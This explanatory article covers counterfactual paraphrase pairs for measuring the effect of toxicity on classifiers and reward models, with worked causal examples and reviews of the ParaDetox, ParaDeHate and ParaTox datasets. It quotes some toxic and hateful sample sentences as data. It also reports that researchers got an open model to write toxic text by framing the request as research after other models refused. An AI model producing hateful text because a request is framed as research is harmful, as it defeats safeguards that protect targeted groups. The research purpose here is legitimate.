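# Counterfactual Paraphrase Pairs: Isolating One Attribute, Such as Toxicity, in Text Data

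## Why one attribute must be isolated, and what a counterfactual text is

A counterfactual paraphrase pair is two texts that should say the same thing and differ in one attribute. An attribute is any property of a text that one can name and change, such as its sentiment, its length, its toxicity or the gender of a person it describes. A toxic text is rude, insulting or hateful, though in practice toxicity means whatever human annotators or a trained classifier label as toxic. Researchers use these pairs to find out which properties of a text affect a system's output. The system may be a classifier, which sorts texts into categories; a language model, which continues or answers them; or a reward model, which scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model to give better ones. The researchers run both texts through the system and treat any difference in output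 as an effect of the attribute.

A civil complaint to a software company might read "The update deleted my saved files. Please restore them." A rude version might read "Your stupid update deleted my saved files. Restore them, you clowns." Both report the same fault and make the same request. Suppose a moderation model, which scores messages so that a website can hide the worst of them, gives the civil version 0.3 and the rude version 0.4. We can conclude that rudeness added 0.1 to the score only if the messages differ in no other way, and even here one could object that the rude version is two words longer.

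### Why comparing toxic with non-toxic texts misleads

An easier method needs no pairs. An analyst takes a large set of comments with toxicity labels, averages the model's scores over the toxic comments and over the rest, and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose that 80% of the toxic comments and 20% of the non-toxic comments are about politics. Suppose also that the model's score starts at zero and rises by 0.5 when a comment is political and by 0.1 when it is toxic.

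| Comments | Share that is political | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80% | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 |
| Non-toxic | 20% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

The raw gap is 0.4, of which 0.1 comes from toxicity and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from the difference in political content. A true pair, in which both versions are political or neither is, gives 0.1. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the effect of toxicity fourfold. If the model ignored toxicity, the gap would still be 0.3. Collecting more comments does not help, because the error comes from the make-up of the two groups.

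Statisticians call this distortion confounding. It arises when the attribute occurs together with another feature that also affects the outcome. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of an online forum where posts under a female icon get fewer likes. The icon itself may put readers off, but the users who choose it may also write more often about childbirth or menstruation, topics that may interest the forum's wider audience less. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, describe the same problem for reward models. If the very negative responses in a test set contain more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing them with positive responses also measures the effect of the typos and formatting.

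The mistake can greatly affect what one does next. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles, some of them about a controversial politician. Articles about the politician also contain particular kinds of adjectives. The classifier has a political bias if the politician's name drives its output, but perhaps not if the adjectives do. Correlations alone cannot show which of the two is responsible.

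An unwanted association can also arise without a common cause, from the way the data were selected. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a data set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, the cut-off alone creates an association between genre and rating in the data set.

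An analyst who knows that politics distorts the comparison can correct for it by comparing comments within each group. Among political comments, the toxic ones score 0.6 and the others 0.5. Among non-political comments, the toxic ones score 0.1 and the others 0. The difference is 0.1 in each group, so any weighted average of the two differences is also 0.1. But many other features of a text, such as topic, dialect, spelling, sarcasm and writing skill, might be correlated with toxicity and also affect the score. Veitch and colleagues call listing every such variable "a herculean task".

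Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, try to replace the list with a numerical summary of all the language outside the attribute, but they run into a trade-off. A crude summary leaves out things that affect the outcome, while a rich one nearly reveals whether the attribute is present, so that hardly any texts match on the summary and differ in the attribute. A pair is appealing here because its two texts can share other attributes without anyone having to think of them in advance. The civil and rude versions of a political comment, for example, are both political.

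Lin and colleagues distinguish the isolated effect of an attribute, 0.1 in the toy example, from its natural effect, 0.40, which includes the effect of the language that usually comes with it. A forum that wants to know how its model scores toxic comments as they actually occur, including their political language, may well want the natural effect. But the natural effect would be a poor guide to whether the forum should worry about how the model treats insults or how it treats politics.

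### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The toy example involves more than one of these levels.

Association concerns what we can learn from observation, such as how high toxic comments score. Their scores follow P(S | T = 1), the distribution of the score S among comments whose toxicity T equals 1. The raw gap of 0.40 is an association.

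Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts. Pearl writes this as P(S | do(T = 1)), where "do" means that someone set the attribute rather than observed it. In principle, a forum could run this experiment by asking randomly chosen users to be rude. Chance would then decide who is rude, so politically minded users would no longer end up mostly in the rude group.

A counterfactual question is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, what would a civil comment that scored 0.3 have scored if it had been rude?

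Pearl's main claim about the hierarchy is that information from a lower level does not settle questions on a higher one. No number of labelled comments can reveal the result of the forum's experiment unless the analyst adds assumptions about what causes what. The experiment in turn does not settle what would have happened to any single comment. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates this last gap with a game in which a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the fall of a fair coin and loses a dollar for guessing wrong. An experiment on many players would find that the choice of guess has no effect on the chance of winning. Yet a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost. The experiment misses this because it averages over all the ways the coin might fall, while the question about a single player holds the actual fall fixed.

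The same gap exists for text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that new sentences sampled from an altered language model have no particular connection with any sentence the model produced before. Asking what a given sentence would have been under the altered model is a question on the top level.

A counterfactual text, then, is the text that would have existed if one attribute had been different and the background circumstances had been the same. In the coin game, the background circumstance is how the coin lands. For a comment, the background circumstances are harder to identify.

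### Structural causal models and the three steps

Pearl's answer is a structural causal model, a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value from its causes and a noise term. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, treats the noise terms as background conditions that the model does not explain. Once they have definite values, the equations determine everything else. Feder and colleagues sketch such a model for documents in *CausaLM*. One function produces the concepts in a document, such as the political figure and the adjectives, from noise, and a second produces the text from the concepts and further noise. One can think of that further noise as everything about the writer and the occasion that the concepts leave out.

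A small numerical model shows how the equations yield a counterfactual. Let T be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a civil one, let L be the length in words, and let S be a model's score:

L = 10 + 5T + U

S = 0.3T + 0.02L

Toxic comments are five words longer because the insults add words. The noise term U stands for how wordy this writer was on this occasion. A civil comment of 12 words scores 0.02 × 12 = 0.24. Pearl's procedure finds what it would have scored had it been toxic in three steps.

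1. Abduction: infer the background noise from the observed text. Since 12 = 10 + 0 + U, the noise U is 2.
2. Action: set the attribute. Discard whatever made the comment civil and put T = 1.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else with the noise as inferred. The length becomes 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 words, and the score becomes 0.3 + 0.02 × 17 = 0.64.

The score rises by 0.40. (That this equals the raw gap in the earlier example is a coincidence; nothing here involves confounding.)

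The first step, abduction, ties the answer to this particular comment. Without it, and with U at its average of zero, the calculation would describe a typical toxic comment of 15 words with a score of 0.60. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) relates this to the hierarchy by explaining that the procedure answers questions about interventions when the abduction step is empty, and questions about associations when the action step is empty.

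Here the observation determines the noise exactly. More often the evidence only narrows it, and the answer is a probability. In another of Pearl's examples from *Sufficient Causes*, two independent fair coins decide whether a room contains oxygen and whether someone strikes a match, and a fire needs both. Striking a match on purpose starts a fire half the time. If we learn that there is no fire, three of the four equally likely combinations remain, and only one of them has oxygen, so the chance that a match would have started a fire falls to one third. If a single coin decides both, the chance falls to zero, because the absence of fire then means there is no oxygen. An experiment would find a chance of one half in either case.

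The three steps require both the equations and the distribution of the noise. We chose both for the toy comment, but nobody has them for a real one. Ravfogel and colleagues note that even complete data from observation and experiment can fit more than one set of counterfactuals.

Keeping the background the same is also a choice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes explicit that in Pearl's approach, the actual and imagined worlds share their background conditions and differ because the action step overrides one of the causal laws. People do not always reason like this. Someone might say that if the customer's complaint had been rude, the customer must have been angrier, and an angrier customer would also have made more typos and threatened to cancel. This reasoning, called backtracking, keeps the laws and revises the background to fit. A paraphrase pair follows Pearl's convention,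 so the imagined customer is exactly as angry as the real one and only the wording is ruder.

### Average effects, and the half of the pair that is missing

One comment is rarely of much interest by itself, and most studies report an average. Write S(1) for the score of the toxic version of a comment and S(0) for the score of the non-toxic version. The average treatment effect is then

ATE = E[S(1) − S(0)]

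where E stands for the average over all comments. The name comes from medicine, with the attribute in the place of the drug. One can also take the average over only those comments that are in fact toxic, which gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), or over only those that are not, which gives the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU).

These effects can differ substantially. In the earlier example, 80% of the toxic comments and 20% of the non-toxic ones are political. If toxicity instead adds 0.2 to the score of a political comment and only 0.05 to that of any other, the effect on the treated is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17, and the effect on the untreated is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. If half of all comments are toxic, the average treatment effect is the mean of the two, 0.125. Researchers who build pairs by making toxic comments civil estimate the effect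 on the treated, while those who make civil comments toxic estimate the effect on the untreated. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two to agree for a reward model, and advise choosing between them based on the question being asked.

All three averages include a term that nobody has observed. The customer who wrote the civil complaint did not also write the rude one at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For any one case, we can observe the outcome under only one of the two conditions.

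In a text comparison the missing item is the second text, whereas in a drug trial it is the outcome, since a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it. A moderation model can score any number of versions of the complaint, but a person or a language model has to write them, and this rewriter is not the original author in the original circumstances. Because the rewriter also has to pick one wording out of many, the effect of the attribute has no unique definition, as *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues.

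### Two meanings of "all else fixed"

In the worked example, the toxic version of the 12-word comment had 17 words. Many people would object that the comparison is unfair because the texts differ in length as well as toxicity. They would prefer a minimal pair, which is two texts that differ only in the attribute of interest. Keeping both texts at 12 words gives a different answer.

| Version of the comment | T | L | S | Rise in score |
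|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 12 | 0.24 | |
| Toxic, length follows from the equations | 1 | 17 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Toxic, length held at 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The rise of 0.40 is the total effect of toxicity, and the rise of 0.30 is its direct effect. The remaining 0.10 is the indirect effect through length, from five extra words at 0.02 each. In both comparisons "all else" is fixed, but for the total effect this means only the background noise, while for the direct effect it also includes what toxicity would have changed, such as length.

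Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a contraceptive pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill can therefore directly cause clots while indirectly preventing them, and its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it were to become pregnant. Discrimination law, by contrast, concerns only the direct effect. Pearl quotes an American court that said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

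Whether to measure the total or the direct effect depends on the purpose. A website operator who wants to forecast how scores would change if users were persuaded to be civil needs the total effect, because civil users will also write shorter comments. An engineer who suspects that the model penalises insults themselves needs the direct effect.

Papers on text use both, often describing them in similar words. Reber and colleagues define their ideal pair as identical except for the attribute, which makes it a minimal pair. Veitch and colleagues also speak of changing one variable and "leaving all else fixed", but in their model of product reviews an enthusiastic reviewer may write more, and the extra length is part of the counterfactual review. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) passes each change through a specified causal model with the noise held constant, so its pairs also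 include the changes that result. Effects from these studies are not directly comparable with one another.

In the toy examples, toxicity makes a comment longer but does not make it political. Politics must therefore stay fixed whichever effect one wants to measure, but length must stay fixed only for the direct effect. In a set of labelled comments, length and politics might correlate with toxicity in much the same way, so the correlations cannot show which features toxicity changes. Deciding that requires a view about how people write.

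A further complication arises when the features interact. In the equations above, toxicity adds 0.3 to the score at any length. Suppose instead that insults count for more in long comments:

S = 0.3T + 0.02L + 0.01 × T × L

The 12-word civil comment still scores 0.24, and a toxic version of 12 words scores 0.66, so the direct effect is 0.42. The 17-word toxic comment scores 0.81, and a civil version of the same length scores 0.34, so the direct effect is 0.47. The effect therefore depends on whether the pair starts from the civil or the toxic text, even though the rewriting was perfect in both directions. Pearl accordingly distinguishes between a controlled direct effect, which holds the intermediate variable at a level the analyst chooses, and a natural direct effect, which holds it at whatever level it had before the change. The two are equal in linear models, but there is no particular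 reason to think that a large neural network is linear in toxicity and length.

### Counterfactual explanations are something else

Much of the work on explaining classifiers uses "counterfactual" differently. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit to an input that changes the system's output. In a typical definition, which *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) includes in a prompt for a language model, the counterfactual of a customer review is a version of it edited as little as possible to receive a different classification.

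To build a counterfactual pair, a researcher chooses an attribute, changes it, and then checks whether the output changes. An explanation is built in the reverse order, with the researcher choosing a change in the output and then searching for an edit that produces it. Suppose the website hides messages that score above 0.35, so it hides the rude complaint, which scores 0.4. The smallest edit that makes the complaint visible again might be to remove "clowns" or, if the model associates "deleted" with abuse, to replace "deleted" with "lost". Either edit would be a good explanation, but the second would not be evidence about toxicity.

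The two kinds of result therefore should not be combined. The search for counterfactual explanations rejects any text that doesn't change the system's output, so 100% of the explanations change it, whatever the system is like. Reber and colleagues make the same distinction about their own work. They want the average effect of an attribute over many pairs, and pairs with no effect count equally towards that average.

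### What a generated pair has to satisfy

Since the true counterfactual cannot be obtained, researchers use substitutes. For example, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its toxic and non-toxic paraphrases as approximations to an intervention on toxicity. A substitute works only if the attribute changes, everything else stays the same, and both texts are ones that somebody could plausibly have written.

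Whether the attribute has changed is the easiest of these to check, but deleting the most obvious words may not be enough to change it. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues remark that a classifier will probably still identify the politician in an article after the name is deleted, so the article keeps the attribute "is about this politician". Similarly, a comment can still be contemptuous after its swear words are removed.

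Off-target changes, which are changes to anything other than the intended attribute, are harder to detect. Reber and colleagues find that reading a sample of rewrites is a reasonable way to confirm that the intended attribute has changed, but a weaker way to notice that the rewriter has also corrected the grammar or shifted the tone. What counts as off-target also depends on which effect is being measured. For example, five extra words of insult are an error in a pair meant to measure the direct effect, but they belong in a pair meant to measure the total effect.

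Plausibility matters because some combinations of attributes hardly occur. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, by Lemberger and Saillenfest, notes that it is often unclear how to define a text in which only one attribute differs, and that the altered text may not match any plausible event. For example, a post about the writer's own pregnancy becomes implausible if the writer's sex is changed from female to male and everything else stays the same. "You are an idiot" cannot be made civil without changing its content, because the insult is all it contains. The survey by Feder and colleagues lists a general form of this requirement, called positivity, among the assumptions behind any causal estimate. Positivity means that every case must have had some chance of taking either value of the attribute. A rewriter can still produce a counterfactual for a text that had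 no such chance, but the system's output on it is evidence about how the system handles strange texts.

Lemberger and Saillenfest avoid the difficulty by leaving the text unchanged and altering the numerical representation that a model computes from it. Feder and colleagues did something similar in *CausaLM*, for the more practical reason that the text generators of the time could not change one concept and preserve the rest. Language models are now much better at rewriting text, so most of the practical obstacle is gone, but the problem of plausibility remains.

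The conditions can also conflict. Suppose the toxic version of the 12-word complaint must also be 12 words long. If the insults need five words, the rewriter has to cut five words of the complaint, and the two texts no longer say quite the same thing.

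## ParaDetox: toxic comments rewritten by people

The simplest way to get the missing half of a pair is to pay someone to write it. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) did this in *ParaDetox* for toxic English sentences from the internet. They wanted training data for detoxification models, which turn rude messages into civil ones, and made no causal claims for their pairs. But they asked workers to remove the offence and keep the meaning, and these instructions nearly define a counterfactual paraphrase pair. Other researchers have since used the pairs as counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues, for example, use them to test a method of steering language models away from toxicity.

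### How crowd workers made the pairs

For the toxic half of the pairs, Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 sentences from each of three existing sources: Reddit, Twitter and a collection of comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had published with toxicity labels. They chose sentences of 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a classifier rated as toxic with more than 80% confidence. Crowdsourced workers then did three separate tasks.

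1. Rewriting. Three workers received each sentence and tried to make it inoffensive without changing its meaning. They could also choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason, for example that removing the offence would change the meaning.
2. Content check. Workers saw the original and the rewrite side by side and answered whether the two meant the same.
3. Toxicity check. Workers saw the rewrite alone and answered whether it contained offences or swear words.

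Several workers performed each check, and the researchers discarded any rewrite if the combined verdict was less than 90% certain. They paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. They paid a worker who declined to rewrite a sentence only if at least one other worker also declined.

This process produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences (60%), for about $812. The share of sentences kept was highest for Reddit (71%), followed by Twitter (66%) and Jigsaw (44%).

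The workers made an average of 1.36 changes per sentence, where a change could cover several adjacent words. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 to 10.4 words. Deleting or replacing a common swear word accounted for 28% of the changes to Reddit sentences and 22% of those to Twitter sentences, but only 3% of those to Jigsaw comments. This may explain why the Jigsaw comments were the hardest to rewrite.

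### Scoring a rewrite

Researchers usually score detoxification with three automatic measures. Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic. Content similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a language model produces for the original text and its rewrite, and it equals 1 when the texts are identical. Fluency is the share of rewrites that pass a classifier trained on judgements of grammatical acceptability. The joint score is the product of the three.

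In their instructions to workers, Logacheva and colleagues used the sentence "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and the rewrite "Do you realize that's wrong?" The table shows scores for this rewrite and two bad ones. For a single sentence, style and fluency are either 0 or 1. The similarity scores are invented for illustration.

| Version | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
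| "Do you realize that's wrong?" | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The original, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "You realize that's, don't you?" | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The joint score multiplies the three measures, so a rewrite that fails completely on one of them scores 0. Even a perfect rewrite would score below 1, because the insult affects the numbers that represent the original, and removing it lowers the similarity. The human rewrites in the ParaDetox test set score 0.96 for style, 0.77 for similarity and 0.88 for fluency, with a joint score of 0.66. A model trained on the other pairs has a joint score of 0.68, slightly higher than that of the human rewrites.

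That difference may not mean much. When Logacheva and colleagues had researchers grade the outputs of several systems by hand, the manual and automatic joint scores hardly correlated. CondBERT, which replaces toxic words with likely substitutes, has the same average similarity as the human rewrites, 0.77, but the graders found that it kept the meaning in only 25% of cases. In one case, it changed "idiotic" to "very interesting".

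The measures are even less suited to judging a pair as a counterfactual, because many off-target changes barely affect their scores. The rewrite in the table replaces "stupid" with "wrong", as intended, but it also turns an accusation ending in "don't you?" into a plain question. "You realize that's wrong, don't you?" would have made the pair closer to minimal.

### One natural half and one edited half

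In every ParaDetox pair, an internet user wrote the toxic sentence spontaneously and a paid worker edited it into the civil one, so the two texts differ in who wrote them and how carefully. Logacheva and colleagues found that workers often corrected typos, punctuation and capital letters, and replaced colloquial phrases with standard ones. Some also swapped neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" for euphemisms. The payment rule may have encouraged these euphemisms, since workers lost money if a checker found the rewrite offensive but not if it was milder than necessary.

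When workers fix typos while removing toxicity, they reintroduce some of the confounding that pairs are supposed to remove. Suppose a moderation model adds 0.1 to a sentence's score for an insult and 0.04 for typos. If half of the toxic sentences contain typos and the workers fix them all, the average gap within pairs is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. The corrections are not part of the total effect of toxicity, because a hurried writer would have left out the apostrophes even in a civil comment.

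Logacheva and colleagues hypothesize that the rewrites resemble translated text, which differs in vocabulary and syntax from text that people write from scratch. They use this to explain why their corpus would probably work poorly for training a model to make civil text toxic. If they are right, a classifier trained on the pairs could partly learn to tell edited sentences from spontaneous ones. Rewriting both halves of each pair would reduce the imbalance, as Reber and colleagues do for reward models.

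Rewriters may also make a comment less emotional. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between detoxification systems in 15 languages, for which native speakers wrote reference rewrites. A language model compared the 600 French rewrites with their originals and labelled 11% as having the same content, 62% as slightly changed in tone and 24% as less emotionally intense. Detoxification should change the tone, but the true counterfactual is a civil message from someone just as angry. In perhaps a quarter of these pairs, then, the emotion changed along with the toxicity.

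Clearer instructions can prevent some off-target changes. The Tatar annotators for the same competition had to keep the original spelling, so when a Tatar comment used only Russian letters, its rewrite did too.

### When the insult is the message

Workers gave up on sentences for several reasons. Some sentences made no sense. Others, such as "ignorant to me means without knowledge", were not toxic, and the classifier had selected them by mistake. Leaving out both kinds does no harm. In the difficult cases, workers agreed that a sentence was toxic but saw no way to say the same thing civilly.

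One such sentence was "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". It contains no swear word, but the claim itself is offensive. By contrast, another sentence in the corpus was "what exactly is your problem here?" with a swear word before "problem", and a worker deleted the swear word without changing the question.

Swearing is mostly a matter of how something is said, so a rewriter can remove it and keep the message. Implicit hate, a hateful claim in ordinary words, is toxic because of its meaning, so even a very skilled rewriter can't remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. In causal terms, the counterfactual that the rewriter would approximate, a civil version with the same meaning, does not exist.

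Many insults fall somewhere in between. For "so why would anyone believe this moron?", one worker wrote "so why would anyone believe this person?", and the checkers accepted it. The rewrite drops the original's reason for disbelief, which is that the person is a moron. Whether this changes the meaning depends on the definition. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) requires a rewrite to preserve only the non-toxic meaning. That definition works well for ordinary moderation, but if the two texts make different claims, a model's output may differ because of the claim rather than the rudeness.

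Dropping the difficult sentences also means that the pairs can at best estimate the effect of toxicity in toxic sentences that somebody could rewrite. Suppose that all 21,000 sentences were toxic, and that toxicity raises a model's score by 0.1 in the 60% that workers rewrote and by 0.3 in the rest. The average effect across the toxic sentences is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, but even flawless pairs would give an estimate of 0.1.

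The most toxic sentences seem to drop out. For the French data, Dementieva and colleagues report that a language model screened out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, which removed about half of the highly toxic sentences and 22% of the moderately toxic ones. The Japanese annotator could rewrite only 600 of 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum, mostly because the others were toxic throughout.

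Narrowing the attribute avoids much of this difficulty. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which added human rewrites in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, defines toxicity as vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hate. Even so, the German annotators produced only 1,103 rewrites from 3,521 toxic sentences. The definition is sensible for collecting pairs, but the resulting pairs come closer to measuring the effect of swearing than the effect of toxicity in general.

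### ParaDeHate: hate speech rewritten by GPT-4o-mini

In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave all three of the crowd's tasks to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They started with the toxic sentences from ParaDetox, which let them compare the model's rewrites with the human ones. They trained one copy of BART, an older text-generating model, on the human pairs and another on the machine pairs, then scored each on held-out sentences from its own data.

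| Pairs used for training | Style accuracy | Content similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Yuan and colleagues call the two data sets comparable, which is fair if the aim is a model that produces clean, readable text. For counterfactual pairs, the human rewrites look better. The drop in similarity suggests that GPT-4o-mini changed more of each sentence than people did. Part of the gain in fluency may also come from tidying the original writer's language, which is an off-target change.

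They then applied the procedure to 11,905 posts from four hate speech data sets. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of them but rewrote 474 of those when given a second prompt, leaving the 8,276 pairs of ParaDeHate. The API fees for the data set totaled $3.39.

These counts imply that GPT-4o-mini's own checks for content and toxicity rejected nothing, since 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 = 8,276. That is worrying because at least one of the published pairs changes the meaning of the original. The original post says that Donald Trump called a congresswoman unintelligent but forgot to add several racist and sexist insults, which the writer supplies. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors", which turns the writer's contempt into a neutral report about Trump. A human worker might well have declined to rewrite this post.

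The 30% of posts missing from ParaDeHate were also left out for a different reason than those missing from ParaDetox. Human workers declined when they saw no way to remove the offence and keep the meaning, while a language model's refusal also depends on its safety training. In a trial on 20 ParaDetox sentences, GPT-4o-mini complied with 80% of the requests and the larger GPT-4o with 70%, so the choice of rewriter partly determines which texts end up in the data.

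The scores on ParaDeHate also show how hate differs from swearing. Deleting words on a list of toxic terms gives a style accuracy of 0.81 on ParaDetox but only 0.65 on ParaDeHate. The classifier also labels 31% of the original hate posts non-toxic, compared with 2% of the ParaDetox originals. Some of these posts may not be hateful (one complains about people who agree with everything the writer says), and others may express hate in words the classifier misses. In either case, a high style accuracy after rewriting is weak evidence that the hate is gone. Fluency rises from 0.47 for the originals to 0.76 for the rewrites, so the two halves of a pair also differ systematically in how well they are written.

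### People and machines in other languages

*MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the ParaDetox procedure to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, and the 2025 competition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) covers two more languages, but notes that most detoxification research still concerns English and other languages with plentiful data.

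Machine rewrites do well in some of these comparisons. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used nine open models to write 16,000 pairs in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They trained one detoxification model on these pairs and another on human pairs, then compared the outputs using GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained on machine pairs won 59% of comparisons and lost 19%, with the rest ties. The machine data set was ten times larger, but a model trained on a subset the size of the human set still won 58%.

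This is good evidence that machine pairs are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they are accurate counterfactuals. Moskovskiy and colleagues kept the rewrites with the highest product of style and similarity, then scored the trained models on the same two measures. They also considered only explicit toxicity. And if rewriters always correct the grammar, a model trained on their pairs will too, and a judge may well rate it higher for that.

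Whether people outperformed the systems in the 2025 competition depended on the measure. On the automatic joint score, the human rewrites averaged 0.854 in the nine languages with training data, and the best system averaged 0.685. But that score partly measures closeness to the human rewrites, which gives people an advantage no system can match. When Dementieva and colleagues also used language models as judges, the gap narrowed, with people at 0.822 and the best system at 0.812. Some systems beat the human rewrites in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew, while people stayed clearly ahead in Tatar, by 0.724 to 0.611.

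Many projects now combine machine and human rewriting. For Hebrew, for example, a language model drafted the rewrites and people corrected them, checking for excessive softening, omissions and added information. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites the Hebrew work as evidence that good pairs still need human verification.

All of these projects start from a toxic sentence that a person wrote. Starting from civil sentences has worked less well. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models make the civil half of ParaDetox toxic again, and trained detoxification models on the result. These models had joint scores of 0.43 to 0.46, compared with 0.48 for a model trained on the human pairs. The generated insults were also more repetitive. The most common swear word in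 one generator's output appeared 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human data.

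## ParaTox: toxic and non-toxic versions written by a language model

Wang and colleagues had a language model write both halves of each pair in their data set, ParaTox. In ParaDetox, an internet user wrote one half and a paid worker wrote the other. ParaTox provides examples for CausalDetox, a method that makes a language model's output less toxic by changing some of its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

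Their definition of a pair follows Pearl. A toxic sentence x⁺ is the counterfactual of a non-toxic sentence x⁻ if it is what x⁻ would have been with toxicity set to true and all other factors fixed:

x⁺ = x⁻ with toxicity = true

The two sentences in a ParaTox pair are meant to have the same meaning apart from the toxicity, so the definition describes a minimal pair. ParaTox omits Pearl's abduction step, so the language model's rewrite in effect relies on a guess about the circumstances behind the original sentence.

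### Two versions of every seed

The starting sentences, or seeds, came from two existing collections. ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, supplied 3,747 non-toxic and 2,767 toxic sentences. Implicit Hate, a set of human-written posts, supplied 7,100 of each.

Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote two paraphrases of every seed sentence. Wang and colleagues asked it for a polite and completely non-toxic paraphrase without irrelevant content. They also asked for a toxic version, explaining that a study of offensive language needed examples.

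They had also tried LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-2-7B, but both often refused to write toxic text. Vicuna-13B usually complied, and they chose it after reading a random sample of its output. They then discarded any paraphrase that was blank, nonsensical or irrelevant to the seed.

| Source of seeds | Seeds | Valid toxic versions | Valid non-toxic versions | Complete pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
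| ToxiGen | 6,514 | 88.4% | 100% | 5,758 |
| Implicit Hate | 14,200 | 99.57% | 100% | 14,139 |

The figures in the last column are correct only if the percentages apply to all the seeds. Wang and colleagues also list 6,566 examples for ToxiGen and 7,094 for Implicit Hate in their experiments, but do not explain why these numbers differ from the numbers of seeds.

This design has two advantages over ParaDetox. First, Vicuna-13B probably corrects spelling and grammar in both versions, so typos and careless punctuation no longer distinguish the toxic version from the non-toxic one. (Such errors cancel out only if the model makes them equally often under both instructions, a condition that also matters for the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues.) Second, the seeds include both toxic and non-toxic sentences, whereas ParaDetox pairs all start from toxic ones. An average over ParaTox pairs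 therefore comes closer to the average treatment effect than an average over ParaDetox pairs.

### Politeness, refusals and lost meaning

The word "polite" in the instruction introduces an off-target change. The complaint "The update deleted my saved files. Please restore them." is already non-toxic, but a model told to be polite might write "I'm sorry to trouble you, but the update seems to have deleted my saved files. Could you possibly restore them?" Suppose a moderation model adds 0.1 to a message's score for insults and subtracts 0.03 for apologies and hedging. The gap between the rude and polite versions is then 0.13, of which only 0.1 comes from toxicity. Asking for neutral wording would have avoided much of this off-target change.

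The instructions also differ in that only the non-toxic one forbids irrelevant content, so the model had more freedom to add material to the toxic versions. For many seeds, it had to add something. For example, "My neighbours moved here from Poland last year" contains no criticism to phrase rudely, so a toxic version has to add an insult or a hostile claim.

The model's refusals remove some pairs selectively. About 12% of the ToxiGen seeds have no valid toxic version, compared with less than 0.5% of the Implicit Hate seeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the toxic content in ToxiGen is more explicit and aggressive, and so more likely to trigger the model's safety training. If they are right, the pairs underrepresent the most aggressive sentences, much as human-written pairs do. But ToxiGen is presented as a data set for detecting implicit hate speech, and its average toxicity score is lower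 than that of Implicit Hate (0.33 against 0.41), though this may be partly because a smaller share of its seeds is toxic. The model may instead have refused more often when a sentence mentioned certain groups, in which case the pairs would mostly contain insults to other groups. Comparing the refused seeds with the accepted ones, by label and by group, could show which explanation is right.

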